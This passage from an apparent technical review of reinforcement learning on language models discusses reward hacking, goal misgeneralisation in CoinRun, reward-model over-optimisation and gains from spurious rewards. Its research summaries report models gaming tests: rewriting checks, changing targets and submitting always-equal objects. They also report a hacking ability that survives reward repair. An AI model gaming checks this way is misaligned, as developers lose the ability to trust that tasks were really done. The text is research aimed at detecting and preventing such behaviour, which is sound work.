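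Across 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes, a higher initial rate of hacking did not always mean hacking took over sooner. The order of the prompts, the number of rollouts per prompt and the learning rate also mattered, and the timing varied between runs with identical settings. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted when half of all rollouts would be hacks in a four-billion-parameter model. Its median predictions were off by 11.3% on average over eight new training setups. Estimates from five real runs of each setup were off by 23.5%, because the median of so few runs is noisy.

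The researchers also used the simulator to identify prompts that contributed disproportionately to hacking and to reorder the training data, then tested these changes in new runs. The best orderings of the same problems let training run 96.6% longer before hacking took over, while ordering problems from easy to hard made it take over sooner. Because real training confirmed the predictions, they are more convincing evidence of where a behaviour came from than a gradient score alone. But the method requires a reliable detector for the hacks, and it does not explain why a particular prompt encourages them.

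### Reading and removing internal features

To find out what changed inside the network, researchers look for patterns in its activity. A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property, such as whether a proposed program is wrong, from the activity in one layer. A *concept direction* is often simpler to compute. It can be computed as the average activity on examples with the property minus the average on examples without it. Researchers then measure the strength of the concept in a new example by how far the network's activity on that example extends along the direction.

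Probes and concept directions can find only properties that someone thought to label. Sparse autoencoders instead learn a *sparse dictionary*, a large set of patterns of which only a few are active at once, and researchers interpret the patterns afterwards. Dictionaries are hard to compare across checkpoints. A dictionary learned before training may have no entry for a pattern that training creates, and if each checkpoint has its own dictionary, researchers must work out which entries correspond. Soubki and colleagues could reuse one dictionary because their training left the measured layer unchanged.

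Being able to read a feature from the network's activity does not mean that the network uses it. In the two-cue policy, the intended cue has size 1 and the shortcut cue has size 2, so a probe for the shortcut reads 2 whether the policy relies on it or not. *Ablation* can reveal the difference. To remove a direction *v* from an activity pattern *h*, researchers subtract the part of *h* that lies along it:

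*h*′ = *h* − (*v* · *h* / ‖*v*‖²) *v*

For the shortcut cue, this changes the activity from (1, 2) to (1, 0). The effect depends on the policy's weights:

| Intended and shortcut weights | Probe reading | Probability of acting before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 (untrained) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 and 0.50 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| 3 and 0 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Ablation can also mislead, because removing any direction from a large network may damage it in ways unrelated to the concept. Researchers therefore compare the result with the effect of removing other directions and check that unrelated abilities are intact.

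### Proxy internalisation

Beigi and colleagues used questions, concept directions and ablation to study what coding models learn about their tests before the models start hacking them often. They studied proxy internalisation, which combines the abilities to assess whether a solution does the task, predict whether the tests will accept it, and explain how a solution could pass without doing the task. Their acronym for it is PRIME, but "proxy internalisation" is clearer because PRIME is also the name of the training algorithm that Mukherjee and colleagues used.

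Beigi and colleagues trained their main model, which had 14 billion parameters, with GRPO on 3,200 competition problems. The proxy reward came from tests with three known weaknesses, and the true reward came from a complete set of tests. The proxy pass rate climbed to 0.86, while the true pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. They counted an answer as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the proxy tests but less than 10% of the complete tests. Hacks eventually made up about 65% of answers. Before hacks made up most answers, answers that passed the proxy tests but only some of the complete tests became more common.

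To measure the three abilities, the researchers put together a fixed set of problems and solutions, including honest solutions, hacks and ordinary failures. At each checkpoint, they asked the model about every solution without showing it any test results. Two other language models scored each reply from 0 to 5. The researchers also measured the model's internal activity at the end of each question, before it began to reply.

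| | Onset in the model's replies | Onset in its internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing correctness | step 27 | step 22 |
| Predicting the tests' verdict | step 47 | step 43 |
| Explaining an exploit | step 103 | step 96 |
| Sustained hacking (at least 25% of answers) | step 164 | |

The early onset of the first ability is weak evidence that the model's judgements were accurate, because the marking scheme rewarded a clear and specific assessment whether or not it was right. At step 40, the model still treated 82% of the hacks in the fixed set as correct solutions in its reasoning and acknowledged the failure in only 11%. By step 200, these figures were 14% and 74%. The model started giving definite judgements long before it could reliably recognise a hack.

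The questions may also have helped the model find its answers. One asked whether a solution could pass a limited test while failing the task, which itself suggests the idea of a loophole. About a third of the exploit reasoning in the model's answers was missing from the reasoning it wrote while solving problems. The model may have known about those exploits without writing about them, or it may have thought of them only when asked.

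The labels seem fairly reliable. The two judges agreed on 94% of them, and their combined labels matched those of human annotators on 92% of 600 checked cases. Judging whole transcripts of an agent's work is harder. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), a model judge that labelled parts of long coding transcripts as hacking had an F1 score of 0.784 against human labels. If it made equal numbers of false positives and false negatives, it would miss about 22% of the hacking passages, and about 22% of the passages it flagged would not be hacking.

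### Forecasting later hacking

Beigi and colleagues combined the three abilities into one score, the share of hacks in the fixed set for which the model's replies earned at least 4 on every ability. The score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. It also helped predict later hacking in ways the current hacking rate could not. When less than 5% of a model's current answers were hacks, the rate 20 steps later was 5% if the score was low and 37% if it was high. Models already hacking 15 to 30% of the time but with a low score reached only 25%.

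This would be a useful warning for developers, since the first group of models would look safe in ordinary monitoring. The evidence comes from 200 checkpoints, but checkpoints from the same run resemble one another, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. The score also relies on examples of hacks the researchers already knew about. A developer who doesn't know a test suite's weaknesses would have to build the fixed set from other exploits, and the forecast might be worse.

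The score also rose with the hacking rate across model sizes. A 1.5-billion-parameter model finished training with a score of 0.10 and a hacking rate of 8%, compared with 0.62 and 48% for a seven-billion-parameter model. But an eight-billion-parameter Llama model tuned to follow instructions could explain exploits better than it used them. It had the highest score in this comparison, 0.82, but its hacking rate was 48%, lower than that of the other instruction-tuned models.

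### Changing the reward

At step 180, when about 40% of answers were hacks, the researchers copied the model and continued training the copies with different rewards. In three copies, they fixed two of the weaknesses in the tests and left one open. Hacking shifted to the remaining weakness, which accounted for 85 to 91% of hacks. The model became better at explaining that exploit 12 to 17 steps before it started using it more. The model had therefore learned something more flexible than a single memorised trick.

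Training another copy on the complete tests suppressed its hacking but did not remove its ability to hack. Its score for proxy internalisation stayed near 0.73, and when the flawed tests were restored, sustained hacking resumed within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps in the original run. A low rate of hacking after developers repair a reward is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the ability.

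As a control, one copy received random rewards unrelated to its answers. Its score fell from 0.74 to about 0.15 over 70 steps, and 4 to 7% of its answers were hacks. The ability therefore doesn't survive every kind of further training, and Beigi and colleagues conclude that a consistent reward helps to preserve it. But the random updates may have damaged the model more generally, including its ability to answer questions about code. The control also began with a model that already hacked, so it doesn't test whether random rewards would have produced the ability.

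### What the directions do

For each of the three abilities, Beigi and colleagues computed a concept direction from high- and low-scoring replies at step 200, then used the same direction at every checkpoint. On held-out examples, the directions ranked a high-scoring reply above other replies 85 to 90% of the time. They did nearly as well on a type of exploit left out of the calculation, while directions computed from shuffled labels did no better than chance.

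Keeping the directions fixed makes checkpoints comparable, but the resulting scores measure how closely an earlier model resembles the model at step 200. If the network represented exploits differently at step 60, the fixed directions could miss them. Internal activity crossed its threshold four to seven steps before the replies did, but the two are measured on different scales, so such a small gap does not establish that the internal change came first. Computing new directions at several checkpoints and comparing them would show whether the representation had changed.

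Removing all three directions lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions or directions from shuffled labels did. Accuracy on coding problems that didn't mention an evaluator fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. Removing a direction associated with successful coding lowered that accuracy to 0.44, so the three directions are at least partly separate from general coding skill.

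But the ablation also reduced the number of answers that passed the proxy tests and some of the complete tests, and more answers failed outright. The directions therefore seem to help the model tailor its answers to its tests in general, including answers that do part of the task. Beigi and colleagues do not present the ablation as a clean way to prevent hacking. Hacking also remained well above zero, so the model must have other ways to hack or represent these abilities along other directions as well.

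Finally, the researchers asked each checkpoint questions unrelated to coding, taken from earlier work on models that become broadly harmful after narrow training. The score for proxy internalisation accounted for 77% of the variation in harmful answers between checkpoints, and it began to rise about 45 steps before the harmful answers did. But both increase during training, so the step number alone would also predict harmful answers fairly well. The earlier rise makes the score a possible warning sign, but the same rewards could have caused both changes at different speeds. Removing the three directions and asking the same questions again would test more directly whether proxy internalisation contributes to the harmful answers.

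## When intended and unintended behaviour earn the same reward

Suppose 60% of a model's answers pass the tests, with 50% solving the task honestly and 10% using a shortcut. After more training, 75% pass. Two very different runs could produce that figure:

| | Start | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solutions | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| Shortcuts | 10% | 5% | 40% |
| Pass rate (proxy reward) | 60% | 75% | 75% |
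| True reward | 50% | 70% | 35% |

In run A, the model improved at the task and used the shortcut half as often. In run B, it lost almost a third of its honest solutions. A developer who plots only the proxy reward would see a gain of 15 points in both runs. If someone can recognise the shortcut, even a small audit would distinguish the runs. A random sample of 30 passing answers would contain about 2 shortcuts in run A and 16 in run B.

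### The identification problem

When two behaviours always earn the same reward in training, the rewards are equally consistent with both. In statistical terms, the rewards do not *identify* which behaviour training reinforced. That depends on other features of the setup.

The two-cue policy makes this concrete. Every training prompt contains both cues, so the expected reward depends only on the logit, *w*ₐ + 2*w*ₛ. Any pair of weights with a logit of 1.25 makes the policy act with probability 0.78, even if one of the weights is zero. How the two weights share the logit depends on the optimiser, the strength of the cues and what the policy had learned beforehand:

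| Setup | Shortcut's share of the logit | Probability of acting on the shortcut alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both weights start at 0, shortcut cue of size 2, plain gradient ascent | 80% | 0.73 |
| Same, with Adam-like steps | 67% | 0.70 |
| Same as the first, with a shortcut cue of size 1 | 50% | 0.65 |
| Same as the first, with the intended weight starting at 1 | 16% | 0.55 |

In the sorting task, a developer can tell the honest solution from the always-equal object by reading the programs. The problem is harder when two policies take the same actions on every training input. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives the example of an assistant that learns a traveller's preferences from her past bookings. Alice dislikes high prices and night flights, but she dislikes stopovers most. She once chose a non-stop night flight priced at 7 over two flights with stopovers, a night flight priced at 4 and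 a day flight priced at 8. Her other booking followed the same pattern. An assistant that models her as hating stopovers but enjoying expensive night flights would predict both choices correctly. But given several non-stop flights, it would book the one she would like least.

Alice's bookings contain no mistakes, but they are consistent with more than one set of preferences. This kind of failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*. The system stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The sorting task needs a different remedy because the feedback itself is wrong.

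### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher Elliott Sober used his son's toy to explain a similar ambiguity in natural selection, in a 1984 passage reproduced on the blog Hodges' Model (2017). The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls and a stack of discs whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. When the child shakes it, only the smallest balls fall all the way down. Each size of ball has its own colour, so if the smallest are green, only green balls reach the bottom. There is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because size determines which balls fit through the holes and colour makes no difference. *From Toys to Games* notes that the two are harder to separate in living things, where traits are often linked and evolve together.

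Class definitions spread in the same way in the sorting example. Training selected answers that define a class, but it selected them because they passed the tests. One can check such a claim by separating the two properties. In the toy, that means painting a large ball green and shaking the toy again.

We can know what training selected for without knowing what strategy the agent learned. Suppose an agent earns reward only by touching a coin, and the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Training selects for touching the coin. But an agent that heads for coins and an agent that heads right will both touch it every time, so training could produce either.

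### CoinRun

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train an agent on 100,000 generated levels of CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. Collecting it earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. The agent's reward rose until it collected the coin reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end of the level.

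An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, so the raw success rate is misleading. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested the trained agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a baseline that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The researchers think the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and getting stuck. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

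*Goal Misgeneralization* reports another replication that used a different training algorithm and ten random seeds. Making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's reward, which is good evidence that it had been hitting the coin by accident.

Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin much more often when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In the replication, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the training levels was enough for agents to find coins in any part of a level.

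A simplified calculation suggests why a few varied levels can matter. If the coin gives a reward of 1, and heading right earns nothing in the 2% of levels that are varied but does as well as seeking the coin in the rest, then seeking the coin earns 0.02 more on average. Under the natural gradient, the log-odds of one behaviour over another change at a rate equal to the difference in their rewards. A policy that seeks the coin in 1% of rollouts at first therefore takes about 230 units of time to seek it in half of them. With 10% varied levels it takes about 46, and with none the proportion never changes.

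The 2% figure does not hold for other tasks. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three maze games and varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and the wrong one required different behaviour. In two of the games, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished the two goals. In the third, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The paper also proves a limit on the reward lost by pursuing the wrong goal. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and 2% of levels distinguish the goals, a policy that always pursues the wrong goal can fall at most 0.02 short of the best possible average reward. Training that stops that close to the best may therefore stop at that policy.

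Abdel Sadek and colleagues got better results by favouring levels with high *regret*, the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent got. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret in exactly the levels that expose it, so it trains on those levels more often. In a maze where the cheese was usually in one corner, 1% of distinguishing levels was then enough. But regret is hard to estimate. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, one version of the method estimated it poorly and did worse than ordinary training.

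The method also needs a reward that is correct in the unusual levels. These games met that requirement, but the sorting task doesn't, because its tests accept the always-equal object no matter how many lists the developers add.

Langosco and colleagues also found that the value network and policy of the same PPO agent had learned different things. The value network's reward predictions were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, although the predictions were highest just before it. So the value network had learned to favour the wall and the policy had learned to move right, but neither had learned to respond to the coin.

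Sometimes the intended objective is unclear too. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training did not determine whether colour or shape was the right choice, and this network was biased towards colour.

Information from outside the training reward can settle such questions. Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom worked at the company Aligned AI, used a proprietary algorithm that examined 50 of the changed CoinRun levels without receiving any reward. The algorithm proposed two reward functions and showed a person an image representing each. The person chose one, and after training on it, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

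### Countdown-Code

In CoinRun the reward was correct, but the levels varied too little. In Countdown-Code the proxy reward is flawed, because rewriting the check earns the same reward as solving the arithmetic problem. Adding more arithmetic problems would not make the two rewards differ. The environment also computes the true reward, so researchers can see which behaviour becomes more common.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models directly by reinforcement learning. Six got better at arithmetic without learning to hack, even though hacking would have earned the same reward. Presumably they rarely or never tried it. The other two learned to hack. One, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, eventually hacked in about 60% of its answers, always by changing the target to a number it could reach.

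The researchers then took models that had not learned to hack and gave them example solutions before reinforcement learning. They had collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the check, a common way to filter such data. But o4-mini had occasionally rewritten the check when it could not solve a problem, and those answers passed too. About 1.2% of the examples they kept, roughly 190, were hacks.

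After learning from these examples, the models still almost never hacked. During reinforcement learning, however, the hacking rates of two models with seven and eight billion parameters rose to between 80% and 90%, while true reward levelled off or fell. In the final evaluation, the seven-billion-parameter model hacked in 96.3% of its answers when it always chose the most probable token, and in 85.0% when it sampled normally.

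About 1% contamination was enough to cause frequent hacking in some models but not all. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model hardly hacked, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. When the researchers removed the hacks from the seven-billion-parameter model's example solutions and repeated the training, hacking stayed near zero and true reward reached about 0.78, which shows that the contaminated examples were responsible for that model's hacking.

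The share of hacks in the examples seems to matter more than their number. A three-billion-parameter Llama model's hacking rate stayed below 20% after it saw roughly 190 hacks among 15,599 examples. In a further experiment, the researchers used sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. At 5%, or 100 hacks, the same Llama model's hacking rate reached about 80%. Two Qwen models of the same size hacked less at 5% than at higher shares.

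The examples also influenced which hack a model learned. The seven-billion-parameter model almost always rewrote the check, whereas the Qwen model trained without examples changed the target. Both hacks earn a proxy reward of 1, so which one a model learned probably depended on what it had learned beforehand.

Khalifa and colleagues also reduced hacking by subtracting 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 from the reward for a hack, so that it no longer earned as much as the intended behaviour. Even the smallest penalty brought hacking below 20%, while true reward recovered and kept improving. In this environment, a penalty requires only a program that detects changes to the files, because every hack involves editing the check or the problem. In other environments, detecting a hack could be as hard as measuring the true reward.

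The prompt may have made hacking more likely. It stated that the model would be rewarded only if the test passed and requested edited versions of both files, which could be read as permission to change the check. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same environment and also found that a model trained only on the proxy reward quickly stopped doing the arithmetic and rewrote the check instead.

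### Over-optimising a reward model

The intended and unintended behaviour may earn similar rewards early in training and only later earn different ones. Wang and colleagues explain why this happens with learned reward models. At first, higher-scoring answers are usually better. With more training, the policy moves toward kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features can largely determine the score.

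*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this in a synthetic setup, where a "gold" reward model stood in for human judges and supplied the labels for training proxy reward models. The researchers optimised a policy against one proxy and used the gold score as the true reward. They plotted both scores against the *KL divergence* from the original policy, a standard measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved. It is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one.

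The gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve had the form

*R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

where *R* is the gain in gold score, *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. By this formula, the gain disappears entirely at *e* (about 2.7) times the distance at which it peaks. If the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 25, for example, it is back where it started at about 185. A developer who sees only the proxy score cannot tell when the policy has passed the peak.

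Larger policies started with better gold scores and gained less from training, but their gold scores peaked at about the same KL divergence from the original policy as those of smaller policies. The researchers also tried a common safeguard, adding a penalty for KL divergence to the reward. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score.

Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. The same formula fit the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length, an obvious feature for the policy to exploit, did not solve the problem.

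Researchers still can't say in advance how much training a given set of preferences will support. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 work varied the amount of preference data without finding a clear law for its effect. The newer paper treats the amount of data and the distance from the original policy as separate budgets and derives theoretical limits, but describes accurate scaling laws as an eventual goal. Proxy and true scores can also diverge when the proxy is an automatic test. The proxy pass rate of Beigi and colleagues' model reached 0.86, while its true pass rate fell to 0.12.

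### What a test has to vary

A test can show which behaviour training reinforced only if it includes cases where the candidate behaviours lead to different results, and it distinguishes only the candidates its designers thought to separate. Moving the coin showed whether the agent was seeking the coin or heading right, but not whether it was heading right or heading for the wall. Testing that required a wall the agent could pass through.

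For the sorting task, developers could vary the lists and the check independently:

| What the model learned to do | New lists, same check | Same lists, check that reads each element |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the list | Passes | Passes |
| Submit the always-equal object | Passes | Fails |
| Hard-code the answers from the training tests | Fails | Passes |
| Look for any weakness in the check | Passes | Passes if it finds another weakness |

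More varied lists alone would not catch the always-equal object, and a stricter check alone would not catch the hard-coded answers. Even both together might not catch a model that looks for weaknesses in general. To find such a model, developers could deliberately leave a new weakness in the check, one that wouldn't help a program that actually sorts the list, and see whether the model uses it.

An agent may also fail on the new cases because they are harder. Langosco and colleagues therefore counted levels where the agent died or got stuck separately from levels where it reached the end but missed the coin. The test also needs a baseline for accidental success, as the 55.50% in CoinRun shows. Developers need to repeat the test during training because proxy and true reward can separate late, so a good result at step 100 may no longer hold at step 200.

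Another approach is to test models on tasks they cannot pass honestly. Khalifa and colleagues cite ImpossibleBench, a 2025 set of such coding tasks, where any pass is direct evidence of a hack. Frontier models of the time cheated on up to 76% of the more realistic versions. These tasks clearly measure whether a model will cheat when it has no other way to pass. But o4-mini rewrote the check mainly when it could not find a solution, so a model's cheating rate on impossible tasks probably overstates how often it cheats on tasks it can solve.

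## When scores rise under rewards that say little about the task

In Countdown-Code, the proxy reward at least separated answers that passed the check from answers that failed it. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained language models on mathematics with rewards that carried much less information, including one assigned at random. (This is not the Shao who proposed GRPO.) One model still improved by more than 20 percentage points, so a higher score after training is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward.

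### The spurious-reward experiments

Shao and colleagues mainly used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Alibaba built for mathematics. They trained it with GRPO, sampling 16 answers to each problem, and varied only the reward rule. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems on which it scored 49.4% before training, and on AIME 2024, a much harder set of 30 problems from an American school competition.

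| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| Chance (half of all answers) | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Any answer inside a box | +13.8 | +10.3 |

A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model with 1.5 billion parameters also improved, though with random rewards it took more than 100 steps to do so. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly under every reward except the random one. But the scores of Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 models usually stayed flat or fell under spurious rewards. The OLMo models made large gains only when training rewarded correct answers.

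Rewarding wrong answers could still reinforce mostly sound reasoning, because Shao and colleagues took those answers from the model's most common responses, and many were close to the right ones. The model also had to state a readable answer to earn the reward.

The gains from random rewards are harder to explain. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so if most of the rewarded answers happen to be correct, most of the penalised ones are too. Rewarding mostly correct answers therefore doesn't explain the gains. Accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points whether each answer had a 70%, 50%, 30% or 0.1% chance of being rewarded. At 0.1%, only about one problem in each batch of 64 would have had any rewarded answer, and the others would have produced no update.

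### How clipping can favour an existing habit

Shao and colleagues proposed that the gain came from clipping. GRPO, like PPO, uses clipping to limit how far one batch can move a token's probability (here about 20%). Under random rewards, a token's advantage is positive or negative by chance and averages zero, so without clipping the upward and downward pushes would cancel on average.

Clipping removes some of these pushes. If a token's probability has already risen by more than 20%, a positive advantage no longer pushes it up, but a negative one still pushes it down. If it has fallen by more than 20%, only the upward pushes remain. The average effect is to return the token to the range around its starting probability, but very likely tokens can't reach the top of that range:

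| Starting probability | Only upward pushes remain below | Only downward pushes remain above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 (impossible) |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

For the token at 0.85, and any other token that starts above 0.833, clipping can only add an upward push. For the token at 0.02, clipping adds a downward push after the probability rises by just 0.004. Over many batches, this difference should concentrate probability on what the model was already likely to write. The effect requires several updates per batch, because no probability has changed yet at the first one, and Shao and colleagues made eight.

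In the Price equation, a random reward has no covariance with any trait, but clipping can make an answer's growth factor depend on how probable its tokens already were. A trait that is more common among answers with higher growth factors then spreads, even though the reward doesn't favor it.

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the trait was *code reasoning*. The model wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28% without. (The paper also gives 29% and 35% for answers without code, but 28% fits the overall score.) Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to 95.6%.

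If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to about 59.5%, roughly half the reported gain. The rest must have come from some other improvement. Shao and colleagues mention that training also made the model less repetitive.

Writing code would not help every model. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its answers but scored 61.5% without it and 39.9% with it. Its gains came almost entirely from problems where it switched from code to words. OLMo2-7B and the Llama models wrote no code, which may explain why amplifying their existing habits helped them little.

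### Inducing the habit and removing the clipping

Shao and colleagues tested the role of code by making the models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4% and its smaller version's from 36.2% to 60.4%. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 19.4 points and one Llama model's by 21.6. Training that rewarded any answer containing the word "python" also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models, and after 20 steps the larger one used code in over 99% of its answers.

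They then withheld the reward from answers that contained code. The reward for boxed answers stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as expected, but the reward for wrong answers worked as well as before on MATH-500 and still helped somewhat on harder problems. Code reasoning therefore causes some of the gains, but not all of them.

The evidence on clipping is less clear. Shao and colleagues removed it from the formula in one run, and in two others they made only one update per batch so that it could never apply. Over 650 steps, none of these runs reproduced the steady rise in code reasoning and accuracy. However, the single-update runs made an eighth as many updates. When they repeated the run with clipping removed using other random seeds, the results varied widely and some runs reached high accuracy, since a single run can drift far even when the average push is zero.

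Shao and colleagues originally left the exact mechanism to future work. In a revised abstract from February 2026, they present clipping as the explanation and add that such gains may not reflect real improvements in capability.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the random-reward training with the same model and similar settings and found nearly the opposite. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping applied to at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary random updates were at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

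That calculation is weaker evidence than the experiment because it compares only the sizes of the two effects. The random updates average zero, while the correction may keep pushing in one direction. If it always did, its cumulative effect would typically overtake that of random steps 17 times as large after about 290 updates. The runs without clipping show that a model can improve under random rewards even when clipping cannot be responsible.

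### Memorised benchmark problems

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation, that Qwen had already seen the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for a Llama model of similar size were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of newly released problems, Qwen reproduced none of the missing text word for word and answered 2% of the problems correctly.

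This is strong evidence of *contamination*, meaning that test problems were in the training data. To test whether contamination explains the gains, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems from random numbers and operations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others. Correct rewards, which were larger for answers closer to the true value, steadily improved the model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these gains mostly disappeared on ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

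Results from Shao and colleagues are consistent with this. On AIME 2025, whose problems postdate the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. But the set has only 30 problems, so each one accounts for 3.3 points.

The arithmetic test differed from MATH-500 in more than whether the model had seen the problems. Long calculations with decimal answers require different skills from competition mathematics, and writing Python without running it may not help much with such calculations. A cleaner comparison would use new competition problems that match MATH-500 in style and difficulty.

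The contamination and clipping explanations are also partly compatible. Wu and colleagues use clipping to explain how random rewards bring out memorised answers, because the tokens of a memorised answer are already very likely. They disagree with Shao and colleagues mainly about whether training amplified memories or a way of reasoning. Some evidence suggests it could have amplified both. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar problems changed, so it had learned more than a list of answers. But when the same questions were set in a different story, it stopped reasoning in code.

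Part of the measured gain may not have depended on either mechanism. Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen base models scored much worse with each question wrapped in the official chat format. Much of the apparent gain only restored the performance the models already had without that format.

### Later tests of the two explanations

Chen and colleagues also trained a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers. With random rewards and clipping, it improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math model did not. The smaller Qwen model was potentially contaminated too, so contamination alone probably doesn't produce the gain. The experiment doesn't show that gains are possible without contamination, because they report signs of it in both the Llama base model and DeepSeek-R1.

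Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to strong models. They define damage as the advantage that correct answers would receive from accurate rewards, minus what they actually receive. With *n* correct answers in a group of *G*, and before dividing by the standard deviation, the expected damage is

*n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*

For a group of 16, the formula gives 4 when eight answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, but also 1.75 when only two are. Accurate rewards would give the correct answers exactly this much advantage, so random rewards leave them with zero on average, however strong the model is. The formula may help explain why training is more stable for strong models, but it does not explain why they improve.

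*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation more directly. The researchers used two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of its main training on web text and one from shortly after the start of *mid-training*, a later stage with more carefully chosen and task-focused text. Each version wrote a set of answers to newly generated arithmetic word problems. The researchers assigned random rewards once, then trained both versions on the same answers and rewards. The table gives the average gain over 16 runs.

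| Who wrote the answers | Gain of the earlier version (points) | Gain of the later version (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | +0.6 | +4.5 |
| Later version | +2.9 | +13.7 |

The later version gained more from either set, even though both versions were rewarded for the same wrong answers. What the network had already learned must therefore affect how much it gains from an uninformative reward, beyond the quality of the answers it samples.

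In ordinary training, where the model kept writing new answers, random rewards raised that later version's score from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points. Four of its eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5%. The problems were new, so the model cannot have memorised them, although it may well have seen similar ones. The effect was erratic across 12 mid-training checkpoints, with average changes ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points and only three above 10 points.

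Mao and colleagues then replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. The best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they also removed the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The model couldn't have learned any mathematics from random tokens. It may have learned to follow the instruction more consistently or to use skills it already had, and the researchers accept that it may only have become more reliable at producing answers.

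The best run is a poor guide to what random rewards do. Random rewards provide no information about correctness, but picking the highest-scoring run adds some because it requires the answer key. The average across runs is a safer guide, and it shows a much smaller gain.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. But the evidence rules out the simplest versions of both explanations, since models have improved without clipping, and have also improved on newly generated problems, whose answers they couldn't have memorised. Oertell and colleagues found no consistent improvement from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithms and evaluations.

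### One attempt and many attempts

If training with correct rewards also mainly brings out existing habits, a model might solve more problems without gaining any new ability. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 5%. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. These are the average results for the two problems:

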